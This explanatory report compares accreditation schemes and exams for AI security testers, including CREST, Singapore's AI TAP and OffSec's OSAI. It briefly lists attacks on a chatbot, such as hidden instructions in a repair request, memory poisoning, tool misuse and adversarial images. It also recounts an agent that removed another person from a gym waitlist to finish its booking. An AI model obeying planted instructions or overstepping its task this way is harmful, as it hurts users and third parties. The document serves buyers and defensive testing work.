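### CREST's rules for testers who use AI

Suppose three firms offer to test the housing association's chatbot. One has signed CREST's AI Charter, another holds the AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation, and the third holds the Security Testing of AI accreditation. CREST has assessed only the third firm on testing systems like the chatbot, although all three can truthfully mention CREST and AI in their proposals.

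In June 2026, CREST published a charter in which organisations publicly promise to use AI responsibly. More than 100 organisations signed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

On 28 July CREST added requirements that it could check. Simpson (2026) announced them on CREST's website and cited research in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that CREST had since studied firms that run threat-led tests and found that 81% used AI beyond experimentation, though they gave it limited autonomy.

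CREST added Domain 7 to its general standard for companies and Annex B to its penetration-testing standard. Domain 7 covers how a firm governs its use of AI, and Annex B covers the use of AI during a test. Poireault described the new requirements as optional, but this seems to be true only of Annex B. Simpson places Domain 7 among the requirements for all service providers. The most detailed public account of both additions comes from Denis Kucinic, who runs operations at Packetlabs, one of the first firms to earn the AI-Enabled accreditation. In *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, Kucinic also calls Domain 7 "baseline" and the annex optional.

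Domain 7 applies whenever AI handles client information, even just to summarise it. It would apply, for example, if a tester pasted a tenant's repair request into a chatbot for help wording a report. The firm needs a policy on AI, a way to keep staff from using unapproved tools, and someone to oversee the work. Staff must also understand what the tools do badly.

Annex B has six parts. The table follows Kucinic's summary and adds an example of how each part might apply to a test of the housing association's original website.

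| Part of Annex B | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Define where AI fits into a test and keep qualified people responsible | AI lists the site's pages, and a tester decides which to attack |
| Scope | Keep AI within what the client authorised | The AI tool does not follow a link to the payment page, which another company hosts |
| Client data | Control where AI tools store and process it | Tenants' records stay out of public chatbots |
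| Attack content | Keep unsafe AI-written attacks away from live systems | A tester reads an AI-written script before running it, in case it deletes repair requests |
| Findings | Have qualified testers confirm flaws and rate their severity | A tester opens another tenant's request by hand before reporting the flaw |
| Reports | Have an expert review everything AI helped to write | A tester checks that the suggested fix suits the site's software |

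Clients would probably notice the rule on findings most, because it should keep false alarms out of reports. It could also be expensive to follow. Suppose an AI tool lists 300 possible flaws overnight. At ten minutes each, a tester would need 50 hours to check them, which is more than the working week the client paid for. A tester in a hurry might approve them all in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The firm's written procedure would be the same in both cases, so an assessor would have to check the logs of real jobs to tell them apart. Even careful checking of the list would not reveal a flaw that both the AI and the tester had missed.

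According to Kucinic, the annex excludes fully autonomous attacks by AI, so a firm that lets a model break into a client's network unsupervised cannot claim that the annex covers that service. Some clients may want such a test, since the best models can now break into a well-defended simulated network without help. But a model can damage a live system in seconds, and a client needs to know who was responsible for stopping it.

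Ten firms had earned the AI-Enabled accreditation by early September: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. More than 50 members had started the process by the day applications opened. The other 40 or so may have failed, may have withdrawn or may still have been waiting. No rejection figures appear to be public.

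Kucinic wrote that the new accreditation rules changed how Packetlabs documented its practices and not how it performed tests, though the same article mentions changes to internal processes. Documentation can still help a client. For example, Packetlabs's contracts now state its promises about AI, including that AI will process a client's data only in an approved country. If no suitable AI service is available there, testers do the work by hand. A client can ask for a test without AI, but Packetlabs will quote a new price for it.

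Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* notes that buyers can refer to the accreditation in procurement instead of relying on a firm's pledge. Buyers should be precise when they do, because a tender that asks only for "CREST AI accreditation" could attract a firm that uses AI carefully but has never tested a chatbot.

### What CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation covers

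CREST launched the standard for testing clients' AI systems on 25 August (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It covers systems that use generative AI, including those built on large language models. CREST treats the model as only one of the places where an attacker might get in. Compare the Cloud lists the other parts of a system that the standard covers, and the table shows what a tester might try on each part of the housing association's chatbot.

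| Part of the system | What a tester might try |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Persuade the chatbot to ignore the association's rules |
| Retrieval and data sources | Hide an instruction in a repair request that the chatbot will later read |
| Memory | Plant false information in one conversation that affects the next |
| Tools, plugins and APIs (connections to other software) | Make the chatbot cancel another tenant's booking |
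| Orchestration (the software that decides what the chatbot does next) | Skip the step that checks who the tenant is |
| Downstream systems | Get the chatbot to send a harmful command to the contractor's scheduling software |

This breadth is a strength of the standard, because a firm that tested only the rented model could send it thousands of harmful questions and never discover that the chatbot could cancel other people's repairs.

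IoT Insider reports that CREST assesses the competence of a firm's practitioners, its testing method, its governance and quality controls, its tools, and how it identifies and evaluates AI-specific risks. The firm must also produce evidence to support its test conclusions. These criteria are sensible, but how much a buyer can learn from them depends on what assessors accept under each one.

If CREST does not require particular certificates for AI testing either, assessors will have little evidence of testers' competence, because few people have tested AI systems for long. A tester may have ten years' experience with websites but only six months with chatbots. Exams for AI red teamers exist, but they are also new.

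If CREST again lets each firm write its own method, two accredited firms could test the same chatbot very differently, even if both methods were clear and repeatable. One might try each attack once and the other 150 times, and the second firm would be much more likely to find an attack that works only occasionally. The published accounts of the standard do not include a minimum number of attempts, so before signing a contract, a buyer would need to ask how many times the firm tries each attack.

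A firm may own software that sends a chatbot thousands of known attacks. This helps catch common problems, but CAISI's experiment with a Claude agent showed that attacks can be much stronger when testers design them for a particular model. An assessor should therefore ask who updates the software's attacks and whether the firm's testers can write their own.

The requirement to support conclusions could mean that CREST reads either the firm's rules for keeping evidence or the evidence from past jobs. Only the evidence from past jobs would show an assessor what the firm delivers to clients.

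CREST does not appear to make applicants attack a test system with planted flaws. None of the published accounts mentions such a test, although assessors could still ask for a demonstration. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said that offering AI security tests and demonstrating the ability to deliver them were "two different things". He is right, but a review of methods and staff is weak evidence of that ability. The payment card industry gets better evidence by making its scanning vendors scan a network whose flaws it already knows.

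### Who can get CREST's accreditation, and who has it

To join the scheme, a firm must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This makes sense for a security scheme, because many attacks on a chatbot go through the ordinary software around it. The requirement also puts AI testers under CREST's existing rules on insurance, client data and complaints.

The requirement keeps out firms that test AI models but do not sell penetration tests. A small laboratory might be very good at getting a model to misbehave, but to join, it would have to start selling penetration tests or work with an accredited partner. The association could still hire such a laboratory, as long as it does not treat the lack of accreditation as a sign of poor work.

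Some firms praised the standard at its launch, before they had been accredited under it. For example, the technical director of Sentrium Security expected it to reward credible providers and said the firm intended to apply. This praise is good evidence that testers want accreditation, but it is not yet evidence that accreditation identifies better testers.

The first four firms to pass were Capture The Bug, which began in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore (Salivio, 2026, *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*). They passed within 11 weeks of the launch. None was among the first ten firms with the AI-Enabled accreditation, which again shows that the two badges are separate.

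With only four accredited firms to choose from, the association should not yet rule out a tester for lacking the badge.

CREST can remove firms that break its rules. Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* reports that formal compliance and disciplinary processes back the requirements CREST added in July. An accredited firm can therefore lose the accreditation it has paid for, whereas a firm that signs the charter makes a public promise. CREST still usually has to wait for a client to complain, which is the weakness described earlier. A client may find a poor AI test even harder to notice than a poor penetration test, because a chatbot that leaks data may have changed since it was tested.

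CREST says on its AI Hub that it plans AI rules for four more of the services it accredits: threat-led tests, threat intelligence, incident response and security operations. Buyers will therefore soon have more badges to tell apart. Like Annex B, the new rules will cover how firms use AI in their own work.

### How Singapore chooses its AI testers

Singapore tried out AI testing on real products before it began to accredit the testers. In a pilot from March to May 2025, the foundation and IMDA paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 30 organisations took part. The foundation and IMDA then opened a permanent "sandbox", which also connects companies with testers. The foundation could therefore draw on this experience when it wrote its criteria.

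Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced AI TAP on 18 May 2026. The country's Economic Development Board said the programme would help companies hire outsiders to jailbreak their AI products and find weaknesses before release (EDB, 2026). AI TAP therefore overlaps with CREST's security scheme, although it mainly covers safety and reliability.

The foundation launched the programme two weeks after its end-of-September target. The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

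The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, lists the criteria. Applicants must sell a testing service for generative AI applications, not just a testing product. This rule is reasonable because the same tool can produce a good or poor test depending on who chooses the attacks and interprets the results.

The foundation examines each applicant in five areas:

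- **Technical competence.** The foundation checks the specific testing services that the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models.
- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances.** The firm must be financially sustainable.
- **Operations.** It must have the staff and systems to take on work.
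- **Business scope.** What the firm says it does must match what it can actually do.

Four of these five areas concern the company more than its tests, though they still matter to clients. If a firm goes bankrupt halfway through a test, the client gets no report, and an administrator may end up holding the client's confidential data. But a commitment to do business in Singapore is an economic condition, not evidence of skill. Judging firms by their track record also has a drawback. The foundation describes the supply of AI testing services as "nascent", so a new firm with talented staff may have few past clients to show.

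### What the technical assessment can show

AI TAP recognises firms for particular services. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Limited recognition suits AI testing because few firms have experts in every kind of harm.

The drawback is that applicants choose which services they are judged on. A firm that claims one easy service would appear on the list as accredited, just like a firm that claims several difficult ones. Buyers should therefore look up which services a firm's accreditation covers, since they can learn very little from the scheme's name alone.

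The foundation says that its accredited firms have "demonstrated technical competency", but does not explain in its public description how they demonstrated it. A firm might have submitted old reports, shown assessors a live test or attacked a system that the foundation provided. Only a test on a system with known flaws would show how much the firm missed. The foundation says that clear evidence, reasonable proof of findings and rigorous documentation are central to the process, which suggests that assessors look at more than written policies.

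Because the guideline is public, every applicant can read it in advance, and a buyer can compare it with a firm's proposal. IMDA also consulted the public on a draft of the starter kit for four weeks and planned to supply tools for the tests through Project Moonshot, its toolkit for AI developers, according to the EDB. But if assessors check only that a firm can follow the guideline, a firm could pass by running only the recommended tests, which would miss attacks that nobody has documented yet.

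The guidelines are already changing. On the day the foundation named the first five firms, IMDA published a second starter kit, for AI agents. Testers using it are meant to examine the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Chee describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who read only the agent's last message might have seen a successful booking and recorded a pass.

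The association's chatbot books repairs, so it has the same problem. If a tenant asks for an urgent visit, the chatbot might cancel somebody else's to make room. The foundation probably didn't assess its first five firms against the finished agent kit, because IMDA had only just released it. Before hiring one of them, the association should ask whether the firm's accreditation covers testing agents.

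### The foundation's warnings to buyers

The foundation warns that its accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is completely safe, and that organisations remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept. It adds that an assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at a particular time, and does not cover later changes or updates.

The foundation says that risks from connecting an AI system to other companies' systems, and from differences in how people deploy it, fall outside the defined scope and may need extra attention. The warning about connections matters most for the housing association, which rents its model from one company and sends bookings to another, so many of its worst risks come from those connections. CREST's standard explicitly includes them.

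On the other hand, a security tester might not look for problems that arise without an attacker. For example, the chatbot could endanger a tenant who smells gas by offering a routine appointment, even if nobody has hijacked it and no data has leaked. A firm that AI TAP has accredited for the relevant service would be more likely to test for this. To cover both kinds of risk, the association might have to hire two firms, or include both in the scope and ask one firm to show it has the necessary expertise.

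Some of the warnings are ambiguous because "the assessment" could mean the foundation's assessment of a testing firm or the firm's assessment of a client's AI system. The warning about later updates makes most sense for a client's system, since the developer may change the model the day after the test. But a testing firm can also change after it is assessed. If the two employees who impressed the assessors leave in November, the firm will still be on the list until the following October.

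### Fees, renewal and removal in Singapore

Firms pay nothing to apply for or hold the accreditation. The foundation says it wants to keep the barrier low for capable testers. Charging no fee helps small firms, although preparing the evidence still takes time. It also means that the foundation, unlike CREST, loses no income when it rejects a firm.

But the foundation has another reason to be generous with accreditation. It wants to build a "pipeline" of testing firms, and Chee describes Singapore's recent tools as part of an effort to establish the country's reputation as a place to test AI. A long list of accredited firms would help with that, and the scheme would look like a failure if the list stayed at five. The foundation could show that it is selective by publishing how many firms it rejects.

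Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal and show that it is still competent. A year is a long time in AI testing, but CREST can leave three years between full assessments. Yearly renewal also lets the foundation add new requirements, such as testing agents, without waiting long for accredited firms to meet them.

The programme's public description does not mention a complaints procedure or a way to remove a firm before its year ends. An unhappy client could presumably write to the foundation, which could decline to renew the firm, but without a published procedure neither the client nor the firm would know what to expect.

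AI TAP is voluntary, so a firm in Singapore can test chatbots for safety without it. But a firm whose AI test includes breaking into the client's ordinary computer systems would probably need the country's penetration-testing licence.

### Accreditation for AI in other countries

No other country seems to have opened a scheme of this kind for firms that test AI. Several have schemes with similar names that assess other things, most often how a company manages AI.

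ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that organisations use to control their AI. National accreditation bodies approve certifiers, who audit companies against the standard. In the UK, UKAS gave its first accreditation for this work to BSI, the national standards body. Singapore launched its accreditation programme in February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

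Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand has approved four certifiers. In the US, the firm Aprio received the same kind of accreditation in July, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

A firm reported to be "accredited for AI" may therefore be accredited only to audit how other companies manage AI. If the association's AI developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the association knows that an auditor has checked how the developer manages its AI work, but not whether anyone has tried to make the chatbot leak tenants' addresses. A testing firm could also hold the certificate, which would be evidence of orderly management but not of skill at red teaming.

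Other schemes assess AI products. BSI launched a group of them in October 2026, covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A good result could help the association choose a model, but not someone to test the finished chatbot, which includes the association's own instructions and database connections.

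In the US, a White House agreement on AI has drawn attention to independent assessments and the people who carry them out. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. The question is still fair, because a developer that can pick any assessor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

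Accreditation bodies could also accredit AI testers as laboratories, in the strict sense that ISO and IEC use. Laboratory accreditation covers specified tests, so it works best when people agree on how to do them. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, says the standard builds on IMDA's starter kit and would make results easier to reproduce and compare. An accreditation body could then check whether a laboratory runs the standard tests correctly. This would suit a test that sends a chatbot a fixed set of questions much better than one in which a tester invents new attacks.

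### The new schemes side by side

The table compares the three accreditations now open by the four things an assessor can examine. A dash means public descriptions of the scheme do not mention that check, though assessors may still carry it out. The entries on CREST's renewal and fees are based on its ordinary terms, on the assumption that these also apply to the AI accreditations.

| | CREST: AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | CREST: Security Testing of AI | Singapore: AI TAP |
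|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The firm's own use of AI in penetration tests | Security of clients' generative AI systems, including connected software | Specific services for testing the safety and reliability of generative AI applications |
| Firm's processes | Rules on AI tools, client data and human review | Testing method, tools and quality controls | Operations, finances and business scope |
| Credentials of its people | Qualified testers must stay in charge | Practitioners' competence | – |
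| Skill on a test task | – | – | Firm must demonstrate competence, but how is unclear |
| Work delivered to clients | – | Evidence for test conclusions, possibly from real jobs | Track record |
| Cost | £1,200 to apply to CREST, plus fees on request | £1,200 to apply to CREST, plus fees on request | No fees |
| Validity | Yearly renewal, full re-assessment every three years | Yearly renewal, full re-assessment every three years | 12 months |
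| Sanctions | Suspension or removal | Suspension or removal | None described, apart from the need to renew |
| First accredited firms | 10 | 4 | 5 |

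## What do the exams for individual AI red teamers verify?

Public descriptions of the CREST and Singapore schemes mention no exam that an AI tester must pass. A client who wants to know about an individual tester therefore has to look at the certificates on that person's CV. More than ten available certificates now cover AI security or AI testing.

Suppose four testers offer to examine the housing association's chatbot. The first passed the OffSec AI Red Teamer exam (OSAI), which OffSec opened on 15 July 2026. The second holds TCM Security's entry-level certificate, the Practical AI Pentest Associate (PAPA). The third is a Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP), a certification from EC-Council. The fourth has version 2.0 of the AI Testing certificate (CT-AI) from ISTQB, a body that sets exams for software testers.

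The table compares the four exams. A dash means that the issuer's exam page does not give the detail.

| | OSAI | PAPA | COASP | CT-AI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of exam | Skill on a live target | Skill on a live target | Mostly knowledge | Knowledge |
| Format | 24 hours to attack a simulated company, 24 for the report | Two days to attack one AI agent application, two for the report | 70 questions in six hours | 40 questions in one hour |
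| Prerequisites | None compulsory, but OffSec advises solid security knowledge | Beginner's IT knowledge | Two years in security, or the official course | ISTQB's Foundation Level certificate |
| Content | Attacks on AI applications, agents and ordinary machines | Attacks such as prompt injection and data leaks | Attacks on models, agents and training data, plus defence | Testing of data, models and generative AI |
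| Pass mark | 75 of 100 points | A successful attack and a professional report | 60–85%, depending on the version | 29 of 44 points (66%) |
| Supervision | Live, by webcam | None, though TCM Security monitors network traffic | Remote supervision available | – |
| Price | From $1,749 with the course | $249 with training and a free retake | From $1,699 with the course | – |
| Expiry | OSAI never, OSAI+ after three years | Never | – | – |

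The COASP pass marks come from EC-Council's candidate page, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, while the course page gives 70–80%. According to the training company Phoenix TS, 65 of the 70 questions are multiple choice and five are practical. If every question carried the same marks, a candidate could pass without answering any of the practical ones.

### How the OSAI works

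The OSAI candidate attacks a simulated company's network, which has two entry points. Each leads through three machines to the server that manages the company's accounts. Once inside, the candidate can also reach a separate AI machine. OffSec does not state how many of the six machines along the way have AI flaws, but the points add up to 100 only if four of them do.

| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
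|---|---|---|---|
| AI machines on the two routes | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Ordinary machines on the two routes | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Separate AI machine | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Account server | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines with no planted flaw | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who fails to break into two of the five AI machines can score at most 70, which is below the pass mark, so everyone who passes has broken into at least four. Following only one route is not enough to pass, because that route, the separate machine and the account server are together worth at most 65 points. The candidate also needs conventional skills to move from one machine to the next. This mix of AI and conventional skills suits the association's chatbot, which an attacker could reach through either the model or the software around it.

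The OSAI is more realistic than the OSCP because two of its machines have no flaws, so candidates have to decide when to give up on a machine.

OffSec expects candidates to use AI throughout, so a pass still does not separate the person's ability from the model's.

### A longer exam with more mathematics

Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced a seven-day practical exam, the Certified Offensive AI Expert. Candidates assess a simulated company's AI systems and must write a commercial-quality report. Individuals get the exam through an annual subscription that includes the training, which Hack The Box developed with Google.

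A penetration tester who passed, writing as Belt, in *Retex*, reports that nobody supervises the exam and that the hardest part of the preparation was the mathematics. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker can leave those numbers alone and adjust the input to increase the errors instead. For an image, the simplest version is

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

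where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The gradient, g, shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and ε keeps the change small. If the association used AI to rate tenants' photos of damp, a tester could alter a photo so that the system rated serious damp as minor, although a person would see no difference.

To calculate g directly, the tester needs access to the model's internal workings. The association rents its chatbot's model and cannot give that access, so it would benefit less from this skill than a company that trains its own image-recognition system.

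### When one success earns full marks

Several of these exams give credit for an attack that succeeds once. In The SecOps Group's C-AI/MLPen exam, candidates have four hours to extract secret keys from eight AI models and need 60% to pass, according to m8sec, who took it. They do not have to write a report.

That leaves about half an hour for each model. At one attempt a minute, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 45% chance of producing the key, so luck matters. An attack that works 20% of the time will almost certainly succeed, and it earns the same marks as one that works 90% of the time, even though a client would want to know the difference.

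For the OSAI, candidates submit an answer for each target and a report that lets a reader repeat the attacks by copying and pasting. This creates a related problem, because an attack that works only sometimes may fail when a marker repeats it. OffSec does not explain how markers deal with this, but it could ask candidates to report success rates.

TCM Security judges candidates on their attack and report, and its exam has no secret keys. This is closer to a job for a client, although the exam covers only one application.

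### What the knowledge test covers

The CT-AI syllabus covers the statistics that the practical exams seem to neglect, so a holder should understand why fifty failed attacks do not prove that a chatbot is safe. In version 2.0, ISTQB added generative AI and red teaming and removed material on using AI to test other software. The syllabus includes hands-on exercises, but candidates may study alone, so a pass does not show that they did the exercises or that they can invent an attack.

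CT-AI also covers problems that arise without an attacker, such as bias in a system's data, while the practical exams concentrate on security. TCM Security's course touches on harmful content and misinformation, but there does not seem to be an established practical exam for testers who look for dangerous advice or unfair treatment.

Buyers should ask which version of CT-AI a tester passed. *Certified Tester Accreditation Guidelines to Evaluate Training for the AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) dates version 1.0 to October 2021. That was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, yet candidates can still take it in English until 21 April 2027 and in other languages until 21 October.

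### Certificates that test something else

GIAC, which sets exams linked to the SANS Institute's courses, offers an Offensive AI Analyst certificate (GOAA). GIAC mainly tests whether people can use AI to attack other targets, for example by writing deceptive emails or creating deepfakes, although the certificate's name suggests attacks on AI systems. Only one of the exam's ten objectives mentions getting past a language model's safeguards. The exam has 56 questions, lasts two hours and has a pass mark of 67%.

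Even so, *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) recommends the GOAA to red teamers who want a GIAC certificate now. The certificate could help someone who uses AI in penetration tests, but the association should not take it as evidence that its holder can test a chatbot.

GIAC's AI Penetration Tester certificate (GAIPT), which covers attacks on language-model applications and agents, is a better match. Until 9 February 2027, GIAC sells it only with a related course. GIAC promises supervised practical tasks in realistic labs. But all of the exam's seven published objectives describe what candidates will "understand" or "be familiar with", and GIAC has not yet announced the number of questions or the pass mark.

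Other certificates are mainly for people who build, defend or manage AI systems. They include GIAC's AI Platform Security exam, CompTIA's SecAI+ and ISACA's AAISM.

### Do the targets resemble real systems?

OffSec and Hack The Box promise exams set in a realistic company network, while TCM Security's exam uses a single AI agent application. None of the three describes a security team that responds to the attack, or safeguards like those on a leading commercial chatbot, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The exams may include some of these defenses, but candidates cannot tell anyone. Belt notes that Hack The Box threatens legal action against people who publish exam content.

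Issuers would also find it hard to give every candidate the same realistic safeguards. If an issuer rents a current model, the developer may change it between exams. An issuer that runs its own copy can give every candidate the same target, but the model will soon be out of date. Flaws in the surrounding software, such as an agent with access to too many records, change more slowly, so an exam built mainly on those would stay current for longer.

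The issuers do not appear to publish a schedule for replacing their targets. OffSec replaces leaked machines in the OSCP and may do the same for the OSAI, but new attacks and safeguards can make an AI target obsolete even if it never leaks. A tester who passed the OSAI in 2026 can still show the certificate in 2036. The OSAI+ expires after three years, but OffSec lets holders renew it through continuing education.

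Contests can offer more current targets. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. A good result would be evidence that someone can defeat safeguards developers use, but little evidence that they can agree a scope, protect a client's data or write a useful report.

### What the issuers claim, and what they can show

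OffSec, Hack The Box, TCM Security and EC-Council sell training for their own exams, usually in the same package, so they profit when people believe AI red teamers are scarce and well paid.

Learn Prompting, a training company that offers an associate certificate (AIRTA+) and a professional one (AIRTP+), makes the most extravagant claims. *AI Red Teaming*, its sales page for the associate exam, advertises an average salary of $191,000 for AI red teamers with at least two years' experience. The sales pages for both exams promise that the badge will show recruiters that its holder is in the "top 1%" of experts, but Learn Prompting does not say how it ranked the experts.

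Neither page gives the exam's format, pass mark or supervision, so a buyer cannot tell whether it tests knowledge or skill. Learn Prompting's certificates expire sooner than the others, after two years for the associate and one year for the professional. Those periods suit such a fast-changing field, but they don't make up for the missing information about the exam.

SecurityBrief reports that Hack The Box justified its certificate partly with results from an AI red-teaming contest in which fewer than half of the registrants completed even one challenge. The company called this a skills gap, but some registrants may never have attempted a challenge.

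No issuer appears to have published data linking a pass to the quality of a tester's later work. GIAC used a formal study to set the GOAA's pass mark, and EC-Council adjusts the COASP's pass mark to the difficulty of each version. These steps make the exams fairer to candidates, but they are not evidence that people who pass find more flaws in clients' systems.

ISC2, the non-profit behind the widely held CISSP security certificate, is at least testing its exam before launch. Poireault (2026) reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers for a trial in December 2026 to learn whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". A trial can reveal confusing questions and inconsistent scores, but to measure predictive validity, ISC2 would also have to compare the volunteers' scores with their work. The exam will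 be of limited use for choosing an AI tester anyway, because only one of its six subject areas mentions testing.

### Who recognises these exams?

The AI certificates have little formal recognition. CREST considers any qualifications a firm's staff hold, so an OSAI might help a firm's application. None of the AI certificates counts towards the UK's CHECK scheme.

Some issuers hint at government approval. GIAC says it designed its AI exams to support the US Defense Department's 8140 framework, which matches cybersecurity jobs with suitable qualifications, but that does not mean the department has approved the exams. Similarly, the US government agency CISA lists a course from the company Tonex, *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, in its training catalogue. The listing does not mean the government has checked whether the course's graduates can test AI systems.

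Employers made the OSCP important by asking for it in job advertisements, and no AI exam seems to have become as important yet. The OSAI is probably the best placed to do so, because employers already know OffSec and the exam is both practical and supervised. But the exam has been available for less than five months, so employers have had little chance to see how people who pass it perform at work. Until then, the association would learn more by asking all four testers for a redacted report from an earlier AI test, with the number of attempts behind each finding.

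## What are governments and evaluators planning for AI testers?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said that the quality of existing certificates was hard to establish and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It proposed building a recognised AI assurance profession.

AI assurance means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes red teaming, bias audits, studies of how a system might affect people, and checks on how a company manages its AI. More than 500 companies worked in this market in the UK in 2024. The government's plans cover all of this work, so someone could one day become a registered AI assurance professional without ever having done red teaming.

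### The three routes the UK considered

The government looked at certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms.

| Route | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and newcomers get a clearer career path | It needs training and qualifications that hardly exist yet, and nobody has agreed where the profession begins and ends |
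| Certify processes | Clients get a more consistent service and know what they are buying | It is slow and expensive, and could suggest that experts agree on methods when they do not |
| Accredit firms | Buyers can look up credible firms in a public directory | Firms offer such varied services that general requirements are hard to write, and few standards exist |

The objections to certifying processes matter a lot for red teaming. The government compared process certification to Common Criteria, the scheme for certifying IT products, which takes six months to a year on average. Many companies stayed out of that scheme because of the cost. If certifying a red-teaming method took as long, the method could be out of date before it was certified, and the firm might have to reapply whenever it improved the method. Firms also combine processes differently for different clients, so a certificate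 for one process would cover only part of a job.

The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two routes. This is only partly convincing, since examining individuals also requires knowing what good work looks like. The government accepted that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature, and decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance requires. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps for AI auditors first, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the market.

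It cited the UK Cyber Security Council as a successful example of building a profession. CHECK testers must now hold the Council's titles, but those titles build on practical exams that already existed. AI assurance has no established exam of that kind. If the government copied the titles without one, it would assess testers' professional conduct but not their technical skill.

The government also worked with the Alan Turing Institute to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that firms relied on training their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. Newcomers had no clear route into the job.

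The government also wants to list the information that each kind of assurance job requires and turn the list into guidelines. Assurance firms told it that clients often withheld what they needed, such as training data or records of how a system had changed. Some clients were protecting trade secrets, while others did not know what the firm needed and might have handed over too much. Such guidelines could help the housing association and its testers settle, before signing a contract, whether the testers would see the chatbot's instructions and logs. They would not oblige the developer of the rented model to share anything.

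The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July, but no awards appear to have been publicly announced.

### The consortium and its first year

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial term of one year. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it should produce five things in that time:

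- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements on access to information
- recommendations on data standards and on making the UK's framework work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify people or register them.

By early December, about halfway through the year, the consortium did not appear to have published any of these. They are not late yet, but nobody outside the consortium can judge so far whether the skills framework will include the ability to attack an AI system.

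The choice of founding members suggests that it may not be the priority. Besides BCS, they are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research institute), the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. They know a great deal about standards, measurement and quality management, but none is a red-teaming firm, and neither CREST nor the AI Security Institute is a founding member. Testing firms may still contribute through an industry advisory group led by the trade association techUK. The National Physical Laboratory could also be very useful, because testers badly need better ways to measure how often an attack succeeds.

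techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) confirms that a certification scheme is the longer-term aim, with auditing as the likely start. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the work. It also offers certificates of its own. If it ends up running the register, it will have helped to write the rules for a service that it profits from, much as CREST's members help to govern CREST.

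Another risk is that buyers might take an entry in the register as evidence of skill, when a person could join by promising to follow a code of ethics. Buyers might similarly mistake CREST's Pathway logo for accreditation.

### Has the new government kept the plan?

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that had convened the consortium, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). The government's website now labels the roadmap a publication of the previous government. But Narayan, who launched the consortium as a minister, kept responsibility for AI and joined the cabinet. On 24 September, O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (2026) reported that BCS was still leading the consortium.

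The work has therefore survived, at least for now. The new government does not appear to have said whether it will create the certification scheme, which was always meant to follow the consortium's first year.

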